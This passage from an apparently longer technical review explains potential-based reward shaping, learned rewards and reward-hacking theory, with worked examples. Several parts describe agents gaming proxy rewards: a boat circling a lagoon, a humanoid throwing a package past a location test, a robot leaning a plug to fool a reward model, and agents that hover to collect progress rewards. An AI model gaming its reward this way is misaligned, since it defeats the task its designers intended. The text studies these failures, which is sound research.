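But anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the practical aim is a good approximation. Ng and colleagues construct one for a simple grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, or otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they approximate V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, so straight-line distance is a poor guide. There they estimate the number of steps left from the number of stages completed,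 assuming that about (5 − n − 0.5)/5 of the journey remains after n of the five stages.

V* can rise while the fraction of a task completed falls, as it can with the jammed plug described earlier. Retreating to realign the plug lowers its progress from 0.9 to 0.6, but if that is the quickest way to get the plug in, each step of the retreat raises V* because success is closer in time. With progress as the potential and γ at 0.95, retreating in one move earns 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.33. With V* as the potential, the same move earns zero and every worse action earns less. The theorem covers both potentials, so retreating is the best policy either way, but with progress as the potential, the robot has to discover this despite an immediate penalty.

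### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what this kind of shaping does to a learner. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each move the algorithm compares the old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and shifts the estimate part of the way towards the new figure. The gap between the two is the *error*:

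error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Suppose one such learner receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros in its table, while a second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. On a first step from B to C in the corridor, the first learner's error is its shaping reward, 0.267. The second learner receives no reward for this step, but its table holds 2/3 for C and 1/3 for B, so its error is also 0.267 (0.9 × 2/3 − 1/3).

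Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners' tables keep changing by the same amounts as long as the learners have the same experiences. If the changes have matched so far, the second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. This difference adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error, so the next change matches too. The extra Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and "softmax", which gives actions with higher estimates higher probabilities.

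For a learner of this kind, the potential is a first guess at the value function, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora recommends skipping the shaping rewards in small problems and writing the guess directly into the table. When the states are continuous, there is no table to fill in, so this is harder and shaping may still be worthwhile. The proof extends to several related algorithms, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes it for others.

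### What remains unproved

The theorem is about which policies are optimal, and it doesn't imply that an agent will find one sooner. If the corridor's potential is reversed, so that A has 2/3, B has 1/3 and C has 0, the first step forward earns −0.37 and stepping back from B to A earns 0.27. The theorem applies to this potential as fully as to the original, so walking to the goal is still the best policy, but the shaping rewards now steer an untrained agent the wrong way at every square. Parr also notes that a "terrible" potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but adds that the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. That limit helps less if the training budget runs out before the agent learns the optimal policy.

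Wiewiora's equivalence helps explain how much the choice of potential can matter. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are below the true ones. If the environment has no randomness, starting values above the true ones keep the growth polynomial, because each result that falls short of the learner's estimate leads it to try something else.

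Even adding the same constant to every potential except the one at the end can affect learning. With γ at 0.9, adding 1 reduces the reward at each step before the last by 0.1 and lowers every return by 1. The ranking of policies is unchanged, but in Wiewiora's terms the learner starts out more optimistic. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found such shifts measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to make the estimates. Some proofs show that shaping speeds up learning, but they apply only to particular constructions and algorithms.

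The theorem also doesn't predict how an agent will behave before training converges. It guarantees that the shaped return ranks unfinished policies correctly, but a training run can still spend most of its time on policies that hover near the goal without reaching it. If researchers stop the run then, they get one of those policies. Robots and language models train for a limited time with algorithms that may never reach the optimum, so for them this limitation matters at least as much as the guarantee.

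Finally, the theorem doesn't protect against a wrong success test. It holds for any task reward R, so shaping preserves the optimal policies even when R is bad. In Coast Runners, adding potential-based shaping for progress round the course to the game score would have left the ranking of policies unchanged, and staying in the lagoon would still have ranked above finishing the race. Similarly, if the simulated humanoid can pass its test by throwing the package, because the test checks only where the package ends up, a potential based on the package's distance from its destination can't make throwing rank any lower. It might well help the humanoid discover throwing sooner.

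## Where the theorem's conditions fail in practice

Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds if the potential depends only on the state, stays fixed during training and equals zero at the end of an episode, and if the formula uses the agent's own discount factor. A potential can also change during training or depend on actions without altering the best policy, but only under further conditions. These conditions are easy to break, sometimes by leaving a single symbol out of the code. The harm depends on which condition fails and on the size of the reward for success.

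### Paying for the level of progress

A level reward pays the agent Φ at every step. An agent that stays for ever at a state with progress φ collects

φ + γφ + γ²φ + … = φ / (1 − γ)

Suppose a robot holds its plug beside the socket and receives a progress reward of 0.9 at every step. If γ is 0.9, holding it there indefinitely has a discounted return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. If inserting the plug gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, hovering is worth nine times as much as finishing. A success reward above 9 would make finishing the better choice, but with γ at 0.99 it would have to exceed 90.

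A time limit doesn't remove the problem. With two steps left, the robot earns the most, 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, by hovering once more and inserting the plug on the last step. A robot that could insert the plug instantly and without fail would wait until the last step. Real insertions take many steps and sometimes fail, so a robot that waits this long may never finish.

If the episode instead continues after success and the robot receives 1 at every later step, finishing is worth 10, only slightly more than hovering. If a failed attempt permanently loses all progress, the robot should try only when its chance of success is above 90%.

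*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) compares a learned level reward with a learned potential. A small vision-language model looked at pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and judged which was closer to the goal, and a second model learned a score from these judgments. One method, RL-VLM-F, added such a score directly to the sparse reward, while the other used it as the potential. On all five tasks in the main comparison, the potential improved on the sparse reward alone. The direct score did about as well on two tasks, opening a window and a microwave, but interfered with learning on the other three.

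The comparison used only five training runs per method and task, and it doesn't isolate hovering, because these tasks keep giving a reward of 1 per step after success. Müller and Kudenko blame wrong judgments by the vision-language model. If the model overrates a state, a level reward gives the agent extra reward for as long as it stays there, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves.

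### Leaving out the discount factor

The raw progress difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), looks almost identical to potential-based shaping. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) shows what separates them:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is potential-based shaping, and over an endless attempt it adds up to −Φ(s₀). What remains is a level reward, shrunk by a factor of 1 − γ. The total is

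−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

*Robo-Dopamine* bases its warning about stagnation on this expression. For a robot that stays at 0.9, the total is −0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 0, which is correct because its progress never changes. The distortion appears when finishing is risky, as well as in the detours discussed earlier.

Suppose the final push works 80% of the time, and otherwise knocks the plug out of reach and loses all progress. With no reward for success, pushing is worth

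0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10

Waiting is worth zero, so the robot waits. Adding a reward of 1 for success makes the robot push, because pushing is then worth 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.70. But if the push works only 40% of the time, it is worth 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.10, so the robot goes back to waiting and never succeeds.

Restoring the missing γ fixes both cases. Waiting at a potential of 0.9 then brings a penalty of 0.09 per step, or 0.9 in total. Pushing brings the same total penalty whether it succeeds or fails, because the robot ends at zero potential either way. The options differ only in the success reward, so the robot pushes whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

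The derivation in *Robo-Dopamine* leaves out the success reward, which determines how serious the problem is. The insertion robot in *Learning to Absorb Corrections* receives raw progress differences plus 100 for success. With a reward that large, the robot in this example would push if its chance of success were above about 0.9%. But in *Robo-Dopamine*'s robot tests, removing the policy-invariant form cut average success from 85.0% to 41.3%, so the distortion may not always be negligible.

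The same algebra covers any mismatch between the two discount factors. If an engineer raises the agent's γ from 0.95 to 0.99 but leaves 0.95 in the shaping formula, the leftover term is −0.04Φ(s′) at every step, which penalizes the agent for spending time near the goal. If the agent waits forever in a state where Φ is 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to −3.6. Changing how often the robot acts can create a similar mismatch. *Robo-Dopamine* ties γ to the length of a step, so doubling the number of decisions per second changes 0.95 to its square root, about 0.975, and the new value must be used for both the agent and the shaping formula.

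### Progress left over at the end

After an episode of N steps, potential-based shaping has added

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), but it can influence where the episode ends. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by setting the last potential to zero, whatever state the episode ends in.

Without that correction, an agent can prefer certain failure to a chance of success. Suppose the robot has one move left, γ is 0.9, and a fully inserted plug has potential 1. The robot can end the episode at progress 0.9, or try a push that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise leaves it with no progress. The table omits the starting potential because it is the same for both options.

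| Treatment of the last potential | Certain failure at 0.9 | 40% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in all cases | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.4 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.76 |
| Set to zero only after success | 0.81 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Set to zero in all cases | 0 | 0.40 |

The mistake in the middle row is easy to make because a programmer may think of success as the end of the task and a time limit as an interruption. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the last potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. The one exception is for learners that add an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut-off. If that estimate is right, it already includes the later deduction, so the last potential should keep its value.

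*Robo-Dopamine* eliminates the leftover term in its proof by assuming that the episode never ends. In an attempt of 200 steps, the term's weight at the start is 0.00004 if γ is 0.95 and 0.37 if γ is 0.995. The term still matters even with the smaller weight, because almost the full potential counts towards the agent's last decision, as in the table.

Setting the last potential to zero makes the potential depend on time as well as on the state, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out. A plug beside the socket has potential 0.9 in the middle of an episode and zero at the time limit, so an agent that can't observe the time can't predict the final deduction. Some researchers deliberately keep a non-zero final potential, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), giving up the theorem's guarantee for faster learning.

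### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential often improves while the agent is training. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can change at every step without altering the best policies, provided that the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Φₜ is the version of the potential in use at time t. The shaping terms still cancel because the same version sets both the reward for arriving in a state and the penalty for leaving it.

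Suppose a robot arrives in a state with potential 0.4, and an update raises this to 0.7 before the robot moves on. The shaping reward for leaving should still subtract 0.4. A program that looks up the latest potential for both ends of each move would subtract 0.7, giving the robot 0.3 too little. If the update lowered the potential to 0.1 instead, the robot would receive 0.3 too much. The robot could exploit this second error if the potential measures novelty and falls with every visit, because it would collect the difference each time it came back.

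According to Bahrpeyma, the theorem also requires that the potentials stay within fixed bounds, that the final one not depend on the agent's actions, and that each version be available when the agent makes the move. If the potentials are calculated from the learner's own value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes the contents of the learner, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

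Many algorithms store past moves in a *replay buffer* and learn from each move repeatedly, so someone has to decide what to do with old shaping rewards. Suppose a stored move led from a state with potential 0.2 to one with potential 0.4, but the latest model rates those states at 0.5 and 0.6, and γ is 0.9.

| What happens to the stored reward | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.16 |
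| Only the destination gets its new potential | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Both states get their new potentials | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.04 |

Leaving the reward unchanged keeps the record accurate, but it can mislead a learner that mixes old and new moves. If the agent later takes a different action between the same two states, that action earns 0.04. The rewards for two equally good actions then differ by 0.12 only because the agent tried one of them earlier. Bahrpeyma notes that updating only the destination breaks the cancellation outright.

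Updating both potentials is consistent because every stored move then follows ordinary potential-based shaping under the latest potential. Müller and Kudenko did this in their 2026 experiments, recalculating all stored shaping rewards after each update. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for the guarantee, but Bahrpeyma's analysis suggests a narrower reading. Each update gives the learner a new problem with the same best policies, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner adapts to the change. If a state's potential rises by 0.3, the correct value of every action there falls by 0.3. A learner that corrects these values one at a time will briefly underrate the first action it corrects relative to the others. This stops being a concern if the potential settles early enough.

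### Advice about actions

Sometimes a designer knows which action is good rather than which state is good. Wiewiora and colleagues extended shaping to this case in 2003 by giving each action its own potential:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. The terms cancel as before, but the remaining term, −Φ(s, a), now differs between actions. Suppose going forward is worth 1.0 and going back is worth 0.8. To recommend going forward, the designer gives it a potential of 0.5 and gives going back a potential of 0. After shaping, the two values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the recommended action looks worse. The agent has to add the potentials back before it chooses an action. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also states this requirement.

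In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into this form, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They wanted a potential whose shaping reward equals the advice:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This has the same form as the equation for the value of an action, with −advice as the reward, so a second learner can estimate Φ alongside the main one. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the main learner only had to add back the initial potential, and that no correction was necessary if that potential started at zero.

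In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the flaw. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential, so adding back the initial potential is correct only for the first move. The problem is easy to see once the second learner has finished. The shaping reward then equals the advice exactly, so the main agent is training on the task reward plus arbitrary advice, with no protection.

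The original experiments used only good advice, which can't reveal this problem. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while the advice gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. From the square next to the goal, finishing immediately gives a total of 1. With the experiment's γ of 0.3, moving away, coming back and then finishing gives 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 if the agent receives the advice in full. The 2015 method failed to converge to the best policy, even when the researchers made the agent explore more at the start.

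Adding back the current potential fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than an agent with no advice. Positive advice drives the potential of a recommended action further below zero as the second learner improves. The agent therefore adds back a larger negative number than the shaping used earlier, which discourages the recommended action.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The main learner sees only the task reward, and the advice acts directly on the choice of action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

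Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The sign is negative because Φ comes from the negated advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero during training, so the advice has no lasting effect. PIES learned the best policy in the small grid with bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose how fast the advice faded by comparing results. Fading it over 5 episodes worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose the best setting in advance.

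*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests these ideas on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but they can learn to chase the bonus instead of the points. PIES did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered.

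The deduction method described earlier can deduct the whole bonus at the end of the episode, which works if episodes are short. In this game an episode can last 4,500 steps. With γ at 0.99, the deduction at the end of an episode that long has to grow by a factor of 1 / 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹. The agent immediately settled on standing still and never scored. Deducting the bonus after one step avoided this growth, but the agent still did worse than one that received the plain bonus with no guarantee.

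The new method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which actions look good. It keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good on task reward, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

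Suppose that following the policy from the current state gives an expected task reward of 1.0 and an expected bonus of 0.5. Another action gives an expected task reward of only 0.9, but it also gives an immediate bonus of 0.6 and leads to a discounted future bonus of 0.4. Its total is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the policy, so an agent trained without a correction would choose it. ADOPS reduces the immediate bonus from 0.6 to just under 0.2, so the action's total falls to just under 1.5.

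Every version of ADOPS outscored the other methods that have guarantees. The version that phased in the corrections as the estimates improved also beat the plain bonus, with a p-value of 0.038 over 20 runs each. This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming, and it comes from one game. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than the original theorem. Unlike ordinary potential-based shaping, which needs no accurate estimates, it relies on estimates of task reward that the agent is still learning. It also relies on training settling into a policy that no small change would improve.

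### The same best policy, but a different learned policy

An agent can fail to learn the task within its training budget even when every condition of the theorem holds. In 2025 Müller and Kudenko examined the potential's offset and scale, neither of which affects the best policy.

They start from the first update in Q-learning. If every action starts with the same estimated value Q₀, a first try raises an action's estimate only if its total reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. In the three-square corridor described earlier, where γ is 0.9, the first step forward earns 0.3. With starting values of zero, this raises the estimate, and the agent tends to repeat the step. With starting values of 5, the threshold is 0.5, so the estimate for the correct step falls. With starting values of −5, the threshold is −0.5, so the estimate rises even for the step back from B to A, which earns −0.33.

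Even with the ideal potential, the optimal value function, learning speed can depend on the agent's starting values. On a 25-by-25 grid with that potential, agents with starting values at or very near zero converged quickly, while those starting at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. Adding b / (γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the last changes each reward along the way by b. The matching choice is

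b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the task's usual reward per step. In a grid where every step costs 1, with γ at 0.95 and starting values of zero, b is 1. This cancels the cost of each step, so the agent can see the progress signal.

The whole adjustment then appears in the reward at the end of the episode. In this example it lowers every potential by 20, so ending the episode gives 20 more reward, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of time. This doesn't change how policies rank over a full episode, but it did affect learning. Some agents learned the route very quickly, while others kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. The agents couldn't see a clock, which probably made the mistake harder to unlearn.

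The effects also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and did ten training runs for each of several offsets b. Only b = 0 and b = 1 produced policies that solved the task reliably. The best policies came from b = 1, which cancels the penalty.

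In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, all positive values of b led to scores near zero. This is probably because, with γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 gives the agent a reward of about 100 for ending the episode, and the quickest way to end it is to let the pole fall. Staying upright earns the same extra reward in the long run, but a new agent first encounters the reward for falling. In both tasks, none of the offsets changed the best policy.

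The scale of the potential matters most when the agent reaches the goal. Moving from the last square of the corridor to the goal earns 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If the designer multiplies the potential by ten, the same move earns 1 − 6.67 = −5.67, so the agent's first success brings a large penalty. The values of the other actions in that square will eventually fall by the same amount, but until then the agent avoids the move to the goal. With starting values of zero and a success reward of 1, the potential should therefore stay between 0 and 1. In their 2026 experiments, Müller and Kudenko capped it at 0.9 so that reaching the goal always earned a positive reward.

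Long tasks raise a further difficulty, because discounting can outweigh a small gain in progress. The shaping reward for a gain of δ is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ) / γ

If a robot's progress goes from 0 to 1 in 190 equal steps of about 0.0053, and γ is 0.99, every step forward earns a negative shaping reward once progress passes 0.52. At 0.6, a step forward earns −0.0008 and standing still earns −0.006, but a new agent has to try both to learn that standing still is worse. Müller and Kudenko write that, for positive potentials, negative rewards for forward steps are more likely at the beginning of an episode, but their formula implies the opposite.

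Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially with progress. With a potential of 32 raised to the power of progress, any gain in progress above about 0.003 earns a positive reward, however far along the robot is. A steeper curve didn't change their results.

In their 2026 paper, Müller and Kudenko tested how a bad potential affects learning. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct judgments at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. When more than half the judgments were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than those with the sparse reward alone, but they still learned the task even when every judgment was wrong. Agents learned clearly faster once 60% of the judgments were correct. The real vision-language model was correct only 48.5% of the time on this task, slightly less often than if it had always chosen the same image,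 and its potential improved only slightly on the sparse reward.

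## What theory says about rewards learned from data

A learned potential can slow an agent's learning, but it can't change which policy is best as long as the shaping formula is intact. Training directly on a learned reward has no such guarantee, so the outcome depends on how much about the true reward can be learned from the data and where the reward model makes mistakes.

### Several rewards can fit the same data

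*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what one could learn about a reward from infinite data. Usually several rewards fit the data equally well, so the true one is only *partially identifiable*. The kind of data determines how much these rewards can differ.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
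| Demonstrations by an expert who never makes a mistake | Any reward under which the same actions are best |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential-based shaping, and any change that keeps each action's average reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards for moves that never happen |
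| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

Such shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every complete attempt, so comparing complete attempts can't reveal it. Comparing clips can reveal it because clips begin and end in different places. The last row assumes that people also compare single moves and empty clips.

Comparisons are more informative when annotators sometimes pick the worse attempt, provided they do so less often when the difference is large. The size of the difference can then be estimated from how often they make mistakes, whereas error-free comparisons give only the order. Suppose annotators always rank a plug seated in the socket above one hovering beside it, and a hovering plug above one on the floor. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit these rankings, and so do 1, 0.4 and 0. A risky push that seats the plug half the time and drops it otherwise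 has an average score of 0.5, which is worse than hovering under the first set of scores and better under the second. More error-free rankings of these three outcomes could not show which set is right.

Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. All four kinds of data in the table meet this condition when the use is finding the best policy in the environment that produced the data. Error-free comparisons do not meet it when outcomes are random, as in the push example.

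### When the environment changes

A simple machine has two buttons and a plug that is either out of its socket (state Out) or in it (state In). The left button inserts the plug, and the right button does nothing. Once in, the plug stays in. The true reward is 1 for every step that begins with the plug in. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, In has a value of 10 and Out has a value of 9.

Suppose a learner watches an expert and arrives at the true reward plus shaping, with those two values as the potential:

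| State and button | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Out, left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Out, right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| In, either | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Pressing left is best under both rewards, so the ambiguity is harmless. Then someone swaps the wires so that the right button inserts the plug. The learned reward still includes a penalty of 0.9 for pressing right and none for pressing left. An agent trained on it presses left forever and gets a true return of 0 instead of 9.

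*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The learned reward in the table is the advantage, and the paper shows that its method recovers the advantage if the form of the reward is unrestricted.

The learned reward fails because it has stored what each button used to do. If the shaping term depended instead on the state the plug reached, pressing right after the swap would correctly earn 0 and pressing left would correctly earn −0.9, so shaping alone doesn't cause the failure.

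A learned reward that takes the next state into account can still fail. Before the swap, pressing right never led from Out to In, so no demonstration shows what that move should earn. A learner could assign it −100 and still fit the data perfectly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of data including the demonstrations in the table above, the learned reward can take any value for an action whose effects have changed.

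Fu and colleagues' remedy is to make the reward depend only on the current state. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier contains a reward for each state and a separate term that absorbs the shaping and can be discarded after training. In the two-button machine, this leaves a reward that is higher by 1 when the plug is in, which still works after the swap. The proof requires that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that the environment links all its states through shared predecessors. Potential-based shaping computed from the state actually reached also survives every change of environment, so Fu and colleagues' claim that only state-based rewards can do so is too strong.

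They tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to run and then lost the use of two legs. Policies trained on the state-only reward scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for policies trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy carried over unchanged from the healthy ant. Restricting the reward to states can also lower scores when nothing changes between training and testing. On a simulated cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while a version whose reward could also depend on actions scored 1,840.

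In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used AIRL to learn a state-only reward in a small maze. The policy trained alongside that reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 scored by policies trained on the true reward. But when they trained new policies from scratch on the finished reward in the same maze, the average score was −27.3. The reward was apparently reasonable along the routes the first policy took and wrong elsewhere.

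### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testing each learned reward by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute, and a bad result could come from the learning algorithm instead of the reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards directly. It first removes any potential-based shaping and then measures how strongly the two rewards correlate.

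To remove the shaping, EPIC calculates m(s), the average reward for moving from state s to a randomly chosen state. Shaping lowers this average by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the averages contain the information needed to cancel the potential. Leaving out actions for simplicity, the standardised reward is

R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where M is the average of m over all states. In the two-state machine, with the shaping term based on the state actually reached, the calculation gives:

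| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Either one, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out to Out | 0 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Out to In | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| In to Out | 1 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| In to In | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The two original rewards have the same best policy, but their correlation across these moves is zero. Standardisation makes them identical. EPIC turns the correlation ρ between standardised rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

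This distance limits the *regret*, the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the truly best policy:

regret ≤ 16K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the comparison data covers the moves the two policies make. If one of the policies makes some move ten times as often as that move appears in the data, K is at least 10. With K at 10, γ at 0.99, a typical reward size of 1 and a distance of only 0.01, the limit is 160. This guarantee is very weak, because when all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200.

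EPIC also includes moves that can't happen, such as In to Out in this machine. Gleave and colleagues included them because they may be possible in another environment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate for moves outside its training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also object, in *STARC*, that the reward's typical size can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. The limit may then be a poor guide to the share of the achievable return at risk. Their family of distances takes the environment's dynamics into account, and a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret relative to the gap between the best and worst returns. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78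 for EPIC. It was harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm task, where the measured distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 instead of zero. The shaped copy was still closer to the original by this measure than any of the other rewards they tried.

All these comparisons need a reference reward. Outside benchmarks, designers rarely have the true one.

### Correlated with success, but hackable

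In a 2022 paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how an agent optimises it. As defined earlier, a proxy is *hackable* over a set of policies if it ranks at least two of them in the opposite order from the true reward. They proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

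A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits. Each reward therefore has a direction in which small changes to the policy raise its return fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar geometric argument to prove a more general theorem that also covers agents planning with a wrong model of their environment.

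In the plug example, the progress reward is 0 for a dropped plug, 0.9 for a hovering one and 1 for a seated one. It ranks success above both failures, and its correlation with success across the three outcomes is 0.58. But training on progress alone favours a robot that always leaves the plug hovering over one that seats it half the time and drops it otherwise. The first robot has a proxy return of 0.9 and never succeeds, while the second has a proxy return of 0.5.

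If each policy available to the robot always produced a single one of these outcomes, this proxy would be unhackable. More generally, any finite set of policies has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added this last condition to the 2022 theorem. The condition excludes sets of two policies, for example, because a proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

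Even when a safe proxy exists, the designer may not find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two particular rooms is safe, because a set of rooms that earns more proxy reward than another never has a lower true value. But if the robot is rewarded for only one room, the proxy is unsafe, because cleaning that room alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two, which has a higher true value.

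Keeping only policies whose proxy return is close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help either. Both sets still allow small changes in every direction, so the theorem applies in full. A much narrower restriction does work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable over a set of two policies, the best policy for that reward and a reference policy. This guarantees that full optimisation won't end below the reference policy, but it doesn't cover the intermediate policies during training.

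Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward is safe under this theorem because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A progress estimate that replaces the true reward almost never preserves that ranking. But training on a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. The definition treats a reversal that lowers true return by 0.001 the same as a disastrous one. It also counts good policies with low proxy returns, which training on the proxy may never find. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict." A designer also needs to know how much true return could be lost.

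### A reward model that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose a reward model scores the last image of each attempt 1 if the plug looks seated and 0 otherwise. In the recorded attempts, 50% of these images show a seated plug, 49.9% show a plug that is obviously not seated, and 0.1% show a plug leaning against the socket so that it looks seated from the camera. The model scores only that 0.1% incorrectly, so its average error is 0.001.

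Two policies are available. One seats the plug 90% of the time and fails obviously the rest of the time. The other always leaves the plug leaning against the socket, which is easy to do.

| Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the plug 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always leans the plug against the socket | 1.00 | 0 |

The best policy for the learned reward never succeeds, so the regret is 0.9. If only one recorded image in a million showed a leaning plug, the model's average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.9. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) calls this gap an *error–regret mismatch*. The average error depends on how often the recordings contain images that the model scores wrongly, whereas the regret depends on how often the new policy can reach those situations.

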